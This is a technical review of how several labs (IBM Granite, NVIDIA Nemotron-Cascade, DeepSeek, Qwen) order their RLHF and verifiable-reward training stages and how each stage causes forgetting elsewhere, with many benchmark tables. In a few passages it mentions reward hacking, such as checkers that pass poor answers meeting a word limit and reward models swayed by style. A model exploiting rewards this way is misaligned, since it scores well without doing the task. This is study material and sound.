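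The settings may still have helped a good deal. With the joint stage's learning rate, RLHF could have moved each weight two-thirds further. The higher β may also have limited the damage. But IBM shows no RLHF run with the ordinary settings, so readers can't tell how much the precautions helped or how much they lowered chat quality.

IBM also doesn't state which model served as the reference policy in each stage. If each stage used its own starting model, the penalty in the mathematics stage would have kept the model close to the version that RLHF had just damaged, and only on mathematics prompts. Chat would then have had no direct protection, just as mathematics had none during RLHF.

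### The missing comparison runs

IBM presumably has evidence for the order of its training stages from the other recipes it tried, but its account includes no results from them. Three more runs would show most of what a developer needs to know.

| Run | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The same schedule without RLHF | Whether the final models are worse at mathematics than they could have been |
| Mathematics before RLHF | How much of the final mathematics score depends on training mathematics last |
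| The RLHF and mathematics prompts mixed in one stage | Whether preventing the drop works better than repairing it |

The mixed run, which would shuffle the two stages' prompts together, seems the most valuable. The stages used 31,424 prompts in total, about 43% of them mathematics. Mixing them would take the same number of steps, about 491, and would give mathematics some weight in most updates. IBM's argument for the joint stage supports this approach, but IBM doesn't explain why it stopped following that argument at the RLHF stage.

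IBM may have had two reasons for training chat separately from mathematics. Experiments on mixed training suggest that chat is harder to combine with other domains than code or science is. A mixed stage would also need one learning rate and one β, and IBM wanted gentler settings for chat than for mathematics. Cai and colleagues compared a joint stage with chat followed by mathematics, but the results differed between Qwen and Llama. They also don't establish which approach is better for Granite, because its chat stage came after a long joint stage that had already covered both subjects.

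A run with mathematics before RLHF would probably score lower on mathematics, since training a subject last usually favours it. The size of the difference would still show how much the schedule depends on its last stage. IBM implies that the stage was needed, but NVIDIA reports the opposite result for mathematics after RLHF in its Nemotron-Cascade models, so the need may be specific to IBM's reward model, prompts or starting point.

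### Other mathematics tests

IBM reports the recovery on two benchmarks, but in its results for the released models, the largest model does surprisingly badly on two related tests, GSM Symbolic and MGSM. GSM Symbolic uses GSM8K problems with the names and numbers changed, and MGSM uses GSM8K problems translated into other languages.

| Test | Model tested | 3B | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Base | 72.9 | 73.5 | 83.8 |
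| GSM8K | Final | 86.9 | 92.5 | 94.2 |
| GSM Symbolic | Final | 81.3 | 83.7 | 75.7 |
| MGSM | Base | 58.5 | 63.7 | 74.4 |
| MGSM | Final | 70.0 | 82.3 | 71.1 |

The 30B model scores highest of the three on GSM8K and lowest on GSM Symbolic. Its two scores differ by more than 18 points, although the tests measure nearly the same skill. On MGSM, it scores 11 points below the 8B model and about three points below its base model. The other two sizes improved on their base models by 12 and 19 points on that test.

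These results can't be attributed to RLHF with any confidence, because IBM gives no SFT scores for either test. The cause could be SFT, any of the four later stages, or how the 30B model formats its answers. A model that solves 94% of the original problems almost certainly hasn't lost the arithmetic needed for the altered ones. The figures do show that recovery on some tests doesn't establish good performance on others. A developer who checked only GSM8K and DeepMind-Math would have concluded that the 30B model was in excellent shape.

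Mathematics is also the only subject in which IBM mentions a drop. The joint stage trained seven subjects besides mathematics and chat, and RLHF did not include those seven either. The final scores suggest that general knowledge held up. Between the base and final models, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose by 0.6, 0.2 and 1.7 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Instruction following and database queries have no earlier scores for comparison. RLHF may not have affected them, or it may have done some damage that IBM considered too small to repair.

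### Granite 4.2 puts RLHF last

On August 25, 2026, IBM released Granite 4.2, a family of models that reason step by step before answering. *Granite-4.2-8B* (2026), IBM's documentation for the middle-sized model, describes a different schedule. The 8B model starts from the same base model as its predecessor and goes through new SFT. It then goes through several phases of GRPO on mathematics, code, science, instruction following, tool use, chat and structured output, followed by a phase of RLHF for helpfulness, conversation and safety.

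IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* divides the earlier phases into two groups. All three model sizes go through "foundational" reinforcement learning, which covers mathematics, science, coding, reasoning and tool calling. The 8B and 30B models then train on longer tasks, such as fixing software and searching for information.

The full order appears in Kili Technology's *Data Story*, a data-labelling company's summary of IBM's documents. For the two larger models, it is:

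1. RLVR on a mixture that includes mathematics, code, science and instruction following, three times over
2. Extra training on instruction following
3. Extra training on competitive programming
4. Two stages of software engineering in real code repositories
5. Work in a computer terminal
6. Web search
7. RLHF

The Granite 4.1 models trained on mathematics last, but Granite 4.2 moves it to the beginning of the schedule. In the larger Granite 4.2 models, six stages separate the last RLVR round from RLHF, and no mathematics stage follows RLHF.

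IBM also changed the reward. Granite 4.1's reward model gave each chat answer a single number. For Granite 4.2, according to Kili Technology, IBM used a generative reward model, a language model that writes its judgement as text, along with a reward for refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to get around the refusals. This kind of reward model may be less likely to score a friendly answer highly when it contains a mistake, though IBM doesn't claim this.

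IBM hasn't explained why it dropped the repair stage. It may have found that RLHF no longer harmed mathematics, or that the harm was too small to justify another stage. Longer reasoning could be part of the explanation, because a model that works through a problem at length before answering can adopt a friendlier style in the answer without skipping steps. IBM may also have cared more about chat and safety, and trained them last so that no later stage could degrade them.

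The final scores are strong but aren't enough to choose between these explanations. On AIME 2025, the models score 78.3%, 86.7% and 89.2%, from smallest to largest. On MMLU-Pro, the 8B model scores 74.0%, compared with 56.0% for its predecessor. Much of that improvement could come from step-by-step reasoning or from the new SFT data, which grew to about 7.2 million examples. IBM lists no Granite 4.2 scores for GSM8K or DeepMind-Math, the two tests on which Granite 4.1's scores fell. AIME is a poor substitute because it has too few problems to detect a small loss.

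## How NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade trains one domain at a time

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models gained some mathematical accuracy during RLHF, whereas IBM's Granite 4.1 models lost some, even though NVIDIA took fewer precautions. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) call their schedule Cascade RL in *Nemotron-Cascade*. After SFT, each model trains on human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering, one after another. They published scores measured after each stage, so readers can see which stages damaged which abilities.

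### Five stages without a KL penalty

NVIDIA trained three models this way, all from Qwen3 base models. Two of them, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, always reason at length before answering. The third, also with 8 billion parameters, is a "unified" model. A tag in the user's message determines whether it reasons first (thinking mode) or answers immediately (non-thinking mode).

Every stage uses GRPO with no KL penalty. The developers make only one update from each batch of answers, so training is strictly on-policy and GRPO's clipping never takes effect. The table gives the settings for the unified model.

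| Stage | Source of the reward | Learning rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | A reward model with 72 billion parameters | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 800 |
| Instruction following | A program that checks each condition | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,100 |
| Mathematics | A program that checks the final answer | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 500 |
| Code | Hidden tests, all of which the program must pass | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 90 |
| Software engineering | A model that compares the bug fix with a human programmer's | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 60 |

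NVIDIA's RLHF stage used a learning rate nearly seven times as high as IBM's stage for Granite 4.1 and probably ran for almost three times as many steps. Multiplying NVIDIA's learning rate by its number of steps gives a rough limit of 0.0016 on how far any single weight could move, about 19 times the limit for Granite 4.1.

The next table shows the unified model's scores after each stage, with the change from the previous stage in brackets. The developers tested IFEval in non-thinking mode and everything else in thinking mode.

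| After | IFEval | ArenaHard | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.8 | 70.0 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 74.4 |
| RLHF | 50.1 (−20.7) | 90.1 (+20.1) | 75.0 (+2.2) | 67.2 (+10.5) | 77.8 (+3.4) |
| Instruction following | 90.4 (+40.3) | 88.0 (−2.1) | 75.2 (+0.2) | 66.7 (−0.5) | 74.5 (−3.3) |
| Mathematics | 92.1 (+1.7) | 87.0 (−1.0) | 81.9 (+6.7) | 67.4 (+0.7) | 75.0 (+0.5) |
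| Code | 90.7 (−1.4) | 87.8 (+0.8) | 80.5 (−1.4) | 71.5 (+4.1) | 75.3 (+0.3) |
| Software engineering | 90.2 (−0.5) | 87.9 (+0.1) | 80.1 (−0.4) | 71.1 (−0.4) | 75.7 (+0.4) |

The large losses all came in the early stages. RLHF raised the ArenaHard score by 20 points but lowered IFEval by 21, and the instruction-following stage then raised IFEval by twice that amount. In each of the last three stages, none of the three models lost more than 2.5 points on any of the 11 benchmarks that the developers tracked throughout.

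All three models' MMLU-Pro scores fell during the instruction-following stage, by 1.3, 1.4 and 3.3 points. The test has about 12,000 questions, so its standard error is only about 0.4 points. The unified model finished training 2.1 points below its score after RLHF, and the other two finished 0.7 points below theirs. Wang and colleagues say that later stages fully recovered most of the losses from the instruction-following stage, but they name ArenaHard as the exception and leave out MMLU-Pro.

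### Why RLHF raised mathematics scores

NVIDIA's RLHF prompts contained no mathematics or competitive programming, yet AIME 2025 scores rose in all three models, by 0.7 to 3.5 points, and LiveCodeBench v6 scores rose by 9 to 11 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to less repetitive and less wordy reasoning. After SFT, small and medium-sized models often wrote so much that 15–20% of their AIME answers were unfinished at 32,000 tokens.

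The RLHF stage indirectly discouraged long reasoning. It cut answers off at 12,000 tokens, and the reward model normally received only the part after the reasoning. If the reasoning hadn't finished, the reward model received the unfinished text instead and usually gave it a low score. A model could therefore raise its reward by reasoning more briefly, whatever the topic. On LiveCodeBench v6, the unified model used far fewer reasoning tokens after RLHF and solved more problems at every difficulty level.

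Much of the gain therefore probably came from fixing a fault that SFT had left. This may help explain the difference from Granite 4.1, which wasn't designed to reason at length and had less padding to remove. It also means a developer whose SFT model already reasons concisely shouldn't expect RLHF to improve its mathematics.

### Four arguments that the schedule should resist forgetting

Wang and colleagues give four reasons why training one domain at a time should cause little forgetting. Their scores support some of these reasons better than others.

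Nemotron-Cascade argues that a model which generates its own training data keeps sampling an old behaviour for as long as that behaviour earns a reward, whereas in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the old examples disappear. This fits the finding of Shenfeld and colleagues that on-policy training keeps a model close to its starting point. But the argument applies only to behaviour that the current prompts call for. The code stage has no prompts for summaries of under 300 words, so the model's samples can't protect that skill. On-policy sampling also gives no protection when the new reward discourages the old behaviour. The RLHF stage was as on-policy as the others, yet IFEval scores fell by 20.7 points in the unified 8B model, 20.8 in the other 8B model and 13.6 in the 14B model.

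Another argument is that reinforcement learning rewards outcomes instead of exact wording, so knowledge that helps earn the reward should survive, and related tasks should improve each other. Results from the mathematics stage mildly support this. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose by 2.3 points in the unified model, 0.1 in the other 8B model and 1.3 in the 14B model. By the same logic, though, knowledge that doesn't help earn the reward has no protection. That could explain the MMLU-Pro losses, since a model can follow an instruction to avoid commas without knowing any chemistry. Shorter reasoning is another possible cause, because the instruction-following stage also reduced the number of tokens the models used.

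The developers accept that forgetting can occur when two domains have sharply conflicting rewards and similar prompts. They expect this to be uncommon, because preference rewards and verifiable rewards both favour better and more accurate answers. The IFEval collapse shows that the conflict can be severe. They attribute the collapse to some RLHF prompts resembling IFEval's, while the reward model favoured qualities that people like over strict adherence to a prompt's conditions. Of the four arguments, this one about conflicting rewards is the most useful guide to where damage will occur. Apart from the loss on MMLU-Pro, the two domains with the most obvious conflict suffered most from each other's training.

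Finally, the developers kept prompts from different domains apart and ordered the stages from general to specialised, so that general behaviours wouldn't overwrite specialised skills. Separating the prompts removes one source of harm but can't prevent forgetting on its own, because IBM also used only general chat prompts for RLHF and Granite 4.1 still lost mathematical ability. The evidence for the order is also weak. An early version of the schedule put mathematics and code before RLHF and instruction following. The developers changed it because models trained with RLHF first started the mathematics stage with higher scores and needed fewer steps, and they report no measurements of forgetting under the old order.

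Another, simpler explanation for the small losses late in the schedule is that the late stages were short. Mathematics, code and software engineering together took 650 of the unified model's roughly 4,550 steps. Even with their higher learning rates, the three stages combined could move a weight slightly less than RLHF alone could. A schedule that ended with 3,000 steps of code might give quite different results.

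The developers didn't train a comparison model on all the same prompts together in a single stage, so their results don't show whether training on one domain at a time causes less forgetting than training on a mixture. NVIDIA has released intermediate checkpoints of the 8B model, so outsiders can at least compare the stages question by question, as Harmon and colleagues recommend.

### Taking mathematics out of RLHF

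The developers removed mathematics and competitive programming from the RLHF prompts because a reward model scores such answers less reliably than a program does. In an early experiment, leaving the mathematics prompts in lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%. That is a small difference on a 30-problem test, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether they repeated the run.

This result is a reason not to grade mathematics with a reward model, but it isn't evidence against training on mathematics and chat together. NVIDIA's experiment scored mathematics answers with the reward model, whereas the proposed mixed stage would score them with a program.

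The mathematics stage has its own small safeguard against forgetting. After each pass through the data, the developers drop problems that the model always or never solves. But they put back a random 1% of the solved problems, in case the model forgets how to solve them, and 10% of the unsolved ones, in case it has learned how.

### A larger reward model

The quality of the reward model clearly affected performance in other subjects. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each for RLHF on AceReason-Nemotron-7B, NVIDIA's earlier mathematics and code model. The 7B reward model encouraged longer answers, and style easily influenced its scores. With the 72B reward model, answer lengths stayed much steadier, and the final AIME 2025 score was about 3% higher than with the 7B one.

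With the 7B reward model, RLHF may have caused a real loss in mathematics. The best checkpoints from three versions of the training scored between 64.6% and 66.0% on AIME 2024, while NVIDIA had earlier reported 69.0% for the starting model. The test settings may have differed slightly, but a loss of three or four points would resemble Granite 4.1's, and would have occurred despite the KL penalty (β = 0.001) in all three versions.

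Training with the small reward model was also unstable. The developers stabilised it by averaging the loss over each answer before averaging over the batch, and by squeezing the normalised rewards to between −1 and 1. These changes raised the number of usable steps from 350 to 950.

With the 72B reward model, the unified model did slightly better without these measures. It scored 75.0% on AIME 2025 and 91.0 on ArenaHard with no KL penalty, compared with 73.8% and 90.0 with β = 0.001. But the run with the penalty also included the other two measures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. A β of 0.001 is also much smaller than IBM's 0.09, even allowing for differences between the two training setups. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a stronger penalty would have prevented the loss on IFEval.

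### Keeping instruction following from undoing RLHF

A program that checks whether an answer meets set conditions can give full marks to a terrible answer. If the request is for a summary within 300 words, any text of 299 words passes. In early experiments, training with the program's score as the only reward lowered the models' chat scores, and the developers found a different remedy for each kind of model.

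NVIDIA trained the unified model on instruction following only in non-thinking mode, after RLHF in both modes. The developers suspect that a model that has just finished RLHF is less likely in this mode to write poor answers that satisfy the checker. The skill carried over to thinking mode, where the model scored 85.3% on IFEval. The two-point drop on ArenaHard may understate the loss in chat quality. The developers measured ArenaHard in thinking mode, which this stage didn't train, so the table doesn't show how much the non-thinking mode lost.

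The other two models have no non-thinking mode, so the developers combined the two kinds of reward. For answer $i$ in a group,

$$r_i=\begin{cases}1+\sigma(\hat R_i) & \text{if the answer meets every condition}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat R_i$ is the reward model's score, normalised within the group in the same way as GRPO's advantages, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Every obedient answer earns between 1 and 2, so even the least likeable one beats any answer that breaks a condition.

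Suppose two of four answers follow the instructions, and their normalised preference scores are 1 and −1. Their rewards are 1.73 and 1.27, and the other two answers receive 0. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are about 1.28, 0.68, −0.98 and −0.98. The update favours both answers that follow the instructions, but gives the better-written one almost twice the weight. If all four answers followed the instructions, the rule check alone would produce no update, but the combined reward would still favour the better-written ones. The stage therefore continues to train on RLHF's objective while it teaches the new skill.

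The combined reward didn't eliminate the conflict. ArenaHard scores fell by 3.6 points in the 8B model and 2.9 in the 14B model, while IFEval scores rose by 37.8 and 25.1. Wang and colleagues give no scores for training with the rule check alone, so how much the combined reward improved on it is unknown.

### Why the second version starts with instruction following

In March 2026, NVIDIA released a second version, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them for each token. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes training stages that are much shorter and run in a different order.

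| Stage | What it trains | Steps | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Requests with checkable conditions | 180 | 0 |
| Joint stage | Science questions, tool use and structured output | 70 | 0 |
| Distillation | Several subjects at once, with earlier checkpoints as teachers | 52 | – |
| RLHF | Helpfulness, writing and safety | About 30 | 0.03 |
| Long context | Questions about long documents | 30 | 0 |
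| Code | 3,500 very hard programming problems | 22 | 0 |
| Software engineering | Bug fixes, first in isolation and then in working software projects | 40–50 for the first part | 0 |

Mathematics has no reinforcement learning stage of its own. The model learned most of its mathematics during SFT, and the distillation stage uses the SFT checkpoint as the mathematics teacher.

The developers moved instruction-following training to the front for two reasons. It can harm chat quality, but later stages can repair that, and their new form of RLHF has a negligible effect on instruction following. Training it early also produces a strong teacher for the distillation stage. Because RLHF came later, they could drop the combined reward and use the rule check alone.

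For the first version, the developers tried putting instruction following before RLHF and found "much worse results". The two findings are compatible if the right order depends on which stage does more damage to the other. In the first version, RLHF left the unified model with only 71% of its IFEval score. The same proportional loss after instruction following would have cut a score of 90.4 to about 64, whereas putting RLHF first risked only a two-point loss on ArenaHard. In the second version, RLHF hardly affected instruction following, so it could safely go later. Li and colleagues' rule for predicting a good order, which is to start with the domain that harms the others most, agrees with the order used in each version.

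The scores support this. The second version scored 83.1% on IFBench after its instruction-following stage and 82.9% at the end, a drop of only 0.2 points over six further stages. Distillation may be partly responsible, since it would have corrected any loss during the joint stage.

Any of several changes could have been enough to make RLHF harmless. Wang and colleagues had predicted that a stronger reward model, one that writes out its reasoning, would reduce the conflict, and the second version uses one. This model describes the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them, and the developers use it to compare every pair among 16 answers to a prompt, or 120 pairs. But they also started from a different base model with better SFT data, added a KL penalty to preserve other abilities, and cut the stage from 800 steps to about 30. By the rough limit used above, RLHF could now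 move a weight by only about 0.00009, close to the figure for Granite 4.1.

The developers also stopped using non-thinking mode in RLHF. Training in both modes slightly improved scores on some benchmarks but lowered instruction following so much that the model couldn't fully regain it. For the first version, the developers had preferred a mix of modes after comparing chat, mathematics and code scores, which would not have revealed this problem. Mixing modes doesn't fully explain the earlier large drop on IFEval, because the two models that used only thinking mode also lost 14 and 21 points.

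*Nemotron-Cascade 2* concludes that the best order is "not a universal constant" and depends on the model's behaviour. Its rule of thumb is to choose the order that causes the least interference while giving priority to the most important domains. This is sensible, but it doesn't tell a developer how to find that order without trying several. The developers acknowledge that a careful order reduces forgetting but doesn't eliminate it, and that scores drifted more as they added training environments. They don't publish a table of scores after each stage, so readers can't check each stage's effect as they can for the first version.

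### The order on smaller models

Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026), an outside group, compared training orders directly in *CARE-RL*. They trained two Qwen models with LoRA on instruction following, chat and mathematics, with 8,000 prompts for each. All the sequential schedules started with instruction following. The chat and mathematics scores in the table each average three benchmarks, and the last column averages all eight benchmarks in the study.

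| Model | Schedule | Mathematics | Chat | IFEval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, then chat | 57.5 | 41.1 | 38.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chat, then mathematics | 59.6 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Joint | 57.8 | 39.1 | 38.9 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics, then chat | 60.3 | 44.9 | 45.0 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Chat, then mathematics | 62.3 | 42.1 | 46.6 | 48.3 |
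| Qwen3-4B | Joint | 60.1 | 43.3 | 45.7 | 47.8 |

The order of training had little effect on the overall average, but whichever subject came last scored two to three points higher than in the other order. Creative writing accounts for all of the difference in chat. With mathematics last, Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.4 on creative writing, down from 43.5 before any of this training.

The scores after each stage look more like IBM's experience than NVIDIA's. The chat stage lowered Qwen3-4B's mathematics score from 52.7 to 48.1. The mathematics stage that followed fully reversed this loss, raising the score to 62.3, slightly above the 61.7 that the model reached with mathematics training alone, but it lowered the chat score by 1.3 points.

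Two differences from NVIDIA's setup may explain why chat training hurt mathematics here. Chat answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, so this stage had no long reasoning to make more concise. The judge that scored chat in the ordinary sequential runs appears to have had only 8 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's experiments suggest that training with small reward models gives worse results in mathematics.

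Zhang and colleagues also propose a way to protect earlier stages without keeping any of their data. After each stage, they find the main directions in which the weights moved. In later stages, they split every update into the part that lies along those directions and the part at right angles to them:

$$\tilde\delta=\delta_\perp+1.2\sum_{s_i>0}s_iQ_i+0.2\sum_{s_i<0}s_iQ_i$$

Here the $Q_i$ are the earlier directions, $s_i$ is how far the proposed update moves along each one, and $\delta_\perp$ is the rest of the update. Movement that continues an earlier stage's changes grows by 20%, and movement that would undo them shrinks by 80%.

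When both runs used a better reward model for chat, this raised Qwen3-4B's overall average from 49.4 to 50.7 and its average instruction-following score from 37.0 to 38.1. The gains are modest, and each result comes from a single training run.

A deeper problem is that the method protects every change a stage makes to the weights, including harmful ones. In the first Nemotron-Cascade, RLHF improved chat but damaged instruction following. Protecting all of its changes might have made that damage harder to repair.

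### NVIDIA's other models

Another NVIDIA group reached the opposite conclusion in the same month the first Nemotron-Cascade appeared. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on every task at once was more stable than the company's earlier staged approach, gave better results overall and led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly). It also says that staged training often makes some abilities worse.

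The second Nemotron-Cascade can be partially compared with Nemotron 3 Nano, which NVIDIA trained jointly from the same base model. The cascaded model scored higher on most benchmarks, including 92.4% against 89.1% on AIME 2025 and 87.2% against 68.3% on LiveCodeBench v6. It did slightly worse on one test of tool use and on translation. However, its SFT data were different and its mathematical ability came largely from SFT, so the higher scores can't all be attributed to the schedule.

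The fairest comparison is on instruction following, because both models were trained on essentially the same reinforcement learning data for it. The cascaded model scored 82.9% on IFBench, and the jointly trained one scored 71.5%. A dedicated stage may have helped the model learn more from that data, although SFT and distillation could also have contributed to the 11-point gap.

NVIDIA's more recent *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two models. The larger model, Super, goes through SFT, RLVR and RLHF. NVIDIA also trains specialist teachers for subjects such as video reasoning and alignment, then combines their abilities through distillation. The smaller model, Lightning, goes through only SFT and RLVR.

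Super also needed a repair stage before any of this began. NVIDIA had extended the base model to handle a million tokens at a time, then trained it on software engineering with inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. After the software training, the model scored 33.5 on a million-token test. NVIDIA then trained it on a further 9 billion tokens of long inputs, about a seventh of the amount used for software engineering, which raised the score to 81.0.

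## Training all domains in one stage: reports from DeepSeek and Qwen

In a joint stage, every update includes prompts from every domain, so the model keeps training on mathematics while it learns to chat. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its mid-sized Nemotron 3 model, gives this as a reason for joint training. IBM gives much the same reason for Granite 4.1's first stage.

Joint training helps in the earlier example, where a single weight makes a model both chattier and more likely to skip its working. During chat training alone, nothing counteracts the skipping. In a joint stage, arithmetic answers that skip the working and are wrong score below the others in their group, so the update pushes the weight back.

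This push gets stronger as the damage grows. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to each problem, and an answer is wrong exactly when it skips the working. GRPO can learn from a problem only if the model gives both right and wrong answers to it. That happens for 56% of problems if the model skips the working 5% of the time, and for 99.5% if it skips the working 28% of the time, as it did after chat training in the example.

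Joint training can still lower a score, because it maximises a weighted sum of the rewards:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_k w_k\,J_k(\pi)$$

Here $J_k$ is the expected reward in domain $k$ and $w_k$ is that domain's share of the prompts. If chat has a share of 0.8 and mathematics 0.2, a gain in chat raises the total even when mathematics loses up to four times as much. Mixed training also protects only the domains in the mixture. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on 21 environments (sets of tasks with their own scoring), using 256 prompts per update. An even split would give each environment about 12 prompts per update, too few for a reliable signal from a single update.

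NVIDIA says that joint training brought stable gains, while training on one environment caused "severe regressions" on other benchmarks, but it gives no figures for those regressions. A single-environment run is also a weak baseline for comparing joint with sequential training, since a sequential schedule goes on to train the other domains.

### What a joint stage costs

NVIDIA separated mathematics from code in its AceReason models because of the wait for slow answers and slow checks. That wait is even longer for software engineering. In *Nemotron 3 Super*, each attempt involves starting an isolated copy of a code repository, letting the model work on it over many turns, and running the project's tests. NVIDIA gave these tasks a separate stage so that they wouldn't hold up the rest.

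Asynchronous training avoids some of the waiting by having some GPUs generate answers continuously while others update the weights. NVIDIA let the generating GPUs fall at most one update behind and sent them new weights even in the middle of an answer, so a single answer could come from more than one version of the model. This makes the data slightly off-policy, but a lag of one update probably adds little forgetting.

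Wang and colleagues also argue that mixing domains makes it harder to choose training settings and to decide when to allow longer answers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best KL penalty strength differs by domain, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. Mixed training can handle this difference, because the code computes the penalty for each answer and can use a different penalty coefficient, β, for each domain. The learning rate is harder to set separately for each domain, because each update changes weights that all the domains share. A developer can multiply one domain's loss by a constant, but with Adam this mostly changes how much that domain influences the step, not the step's size.

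Rewards on different scales cause another problem. A mathematics checker might return 0 or 1 while a reward model gives scores from 3 to 9. The table shows the advantage of the best answer in each of three groups of four answers, calculated in three ways. The last column treats the two chat groups as all the chat data in the batch.

| Rewards in the group | Subtract the group's mean | Then divide by the group's standard deviation | Or divide by the domain's standard deviation |
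|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Chat: 9, 7, 5, 3 | 3.00 | 1.34 | 1.90 |
| Chat: 3.2, 3.1, 3.1, 3.0 | 0.10 | 1.41 | 0.06 |

If the developer only subtracts the mean, the first chat prompt has four times the influence of the mathematics prompt just because its rewards are on a larger scale. Standard GRPO fixes this but gives the near-tie in the last row as much influence as a clear difference in quality. Dividing by the domain's standard deviation avoids both problems. *Player-1* (2026) uses a version of this method to train one model in many game environments with different reward scales.

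DeepSeek-V3.2's version of GRPO subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the balance between domains depended partly on the scale of each domain's rewards, which DeepSeek doesn't report.

### DeepSeek-V3.2: a claim without a comparison

For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist model for each domain with large-scale reinforcement learning. It used the specialists to generate training data for a single model, then trained that model for thousands of GRPO steps in one stage that combined reasoning, agent tasks (working with tools over many turns) and human preferences. Rule-based rewards scored the reasoning and agent tasks, and a generative reward model scored general requests against a separate list of criteria for each prompt.

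DeepSeek says that training all domains in one stage balances performance across them and avoids the catastrophic forgetting common in multi-stage training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* doesn't include a run with separate stages, or scores from before and after the joint stage, to support this claim. The final model scored 93.1% on AIME 2025 and 85.0% on MMLU-Pro, but a sequential schedule might have done as well.

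DeepSeek's most relevant evidence is its report that the model trained on the specialists' data performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and that the later reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap. If so, training all domains together reduced performance very little. But DeepSeek doesn't publish the specialists' scores.

It does publish scores for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an experimental version whose reinforcement learning used only reasoning data. The numbers in brackets are the average number of tokens per answer. HMMT is another mathematics competition.

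| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1 (16,000) | 96.0 (23,000) |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.5 (19,000) | 99.2 (27,000) |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3 (16,000) | 88.7 (27,000) |
| GPQA | 82.4 (8,000 or fewer) | 85.7 (16,000 or fewer) |

Speciale scores 2.9 to 6.7 points higher on all four tests, but mixing domains isn't the only difference between the models. DeepSeek also relaxed Speciale's penalty on long answers and added data and a reward method for mathematical proofs. Speciale wrote at least 40% more tokens on each test, averaging about 16,000 on GPQA compared with about 7,000 for the other model. DeepSeek attributes the higher scores to this extra reasoning. Since the other changes probably helped Speciale too, the gaps are best treated as a rough upper limit on how much the joint stage lowered reasoning scores.

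Another experiment suggests that the mixture needs to be broad, because training on a few domains may not improve the others. Reinforcement learning on invented agent tasks improved scores on three tests of tool use, while training only on code and search did not.

DeepSeek also changed the KL penalty to keep long runs stable. The usual K3 estimate can produce very large updates when a token is much less likely under the policy than under the reference. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the policy gives it 0.001, using K3 in the loss raises the token's probability with a weight of 799. DeepSeek multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that generated the answer. When those two policies are the same, the weight falls to $\log 800$, or about 6.7, which is the correct gradient of the reverse KL. This change may reduce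 protection against forgetting, because forward KL preserved more mathematical ability in the Qwen3 experiments described earlier.

### DeepSeek-R1 added preferences only at the end

DeepSeek had already mixed the two kinds of reward in the final stage of training DeepSeek-R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek added general prompts and preference rewards only for the last 400, because more steps with preference rewards might lead to reward hacking. The paper doesn't mention forgetting as a reason.

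The next table shows scores at four points in the pipeline.

| Benchmark | After first SFT | After reasoning RL | After second SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |

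The final stage raised the two chat scores by 17 and 25 points without lowering any mathematics or code score. Of the 21 scores that DeepSeek tracked, only three fell, all on tests of knowledge. Two fell by 0.2 points and Chinese SimpleQA fell by 3.2.

This is encouraging for joint training, but the table has no scores from step 1,300, just before the preference rewards began. The AIME score might have risen four points by then and lost two afterward, which would give the same final score. The stage does show that a developer can finish with preference training and still get a net gain in mathematics. The KL penalty probably wasn't responsible for that gain, because DeepSeek used a coefficient of only 0.001 in the first reinforcement learning stage and says it kept most of those settings for this stage.

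### Qwen3 accepted a small loss

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a clearer record of lost performance. Qwen trained its largest models in four stages. The first was SFT on long reasoning, and the second was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The third, "thinking mode fusion", was another round of SFT that taught the model to answer with or without reasoning first. The fourth, "general RL", covered more than 20 tasks with a mixture of rule-based and model-based rewards.

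The scores below are for Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. ToolUse is Qwen's own test.

| Benchmark | After reasoning RL | After thinking mode fusion | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| ArenaHard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| ToolUse | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

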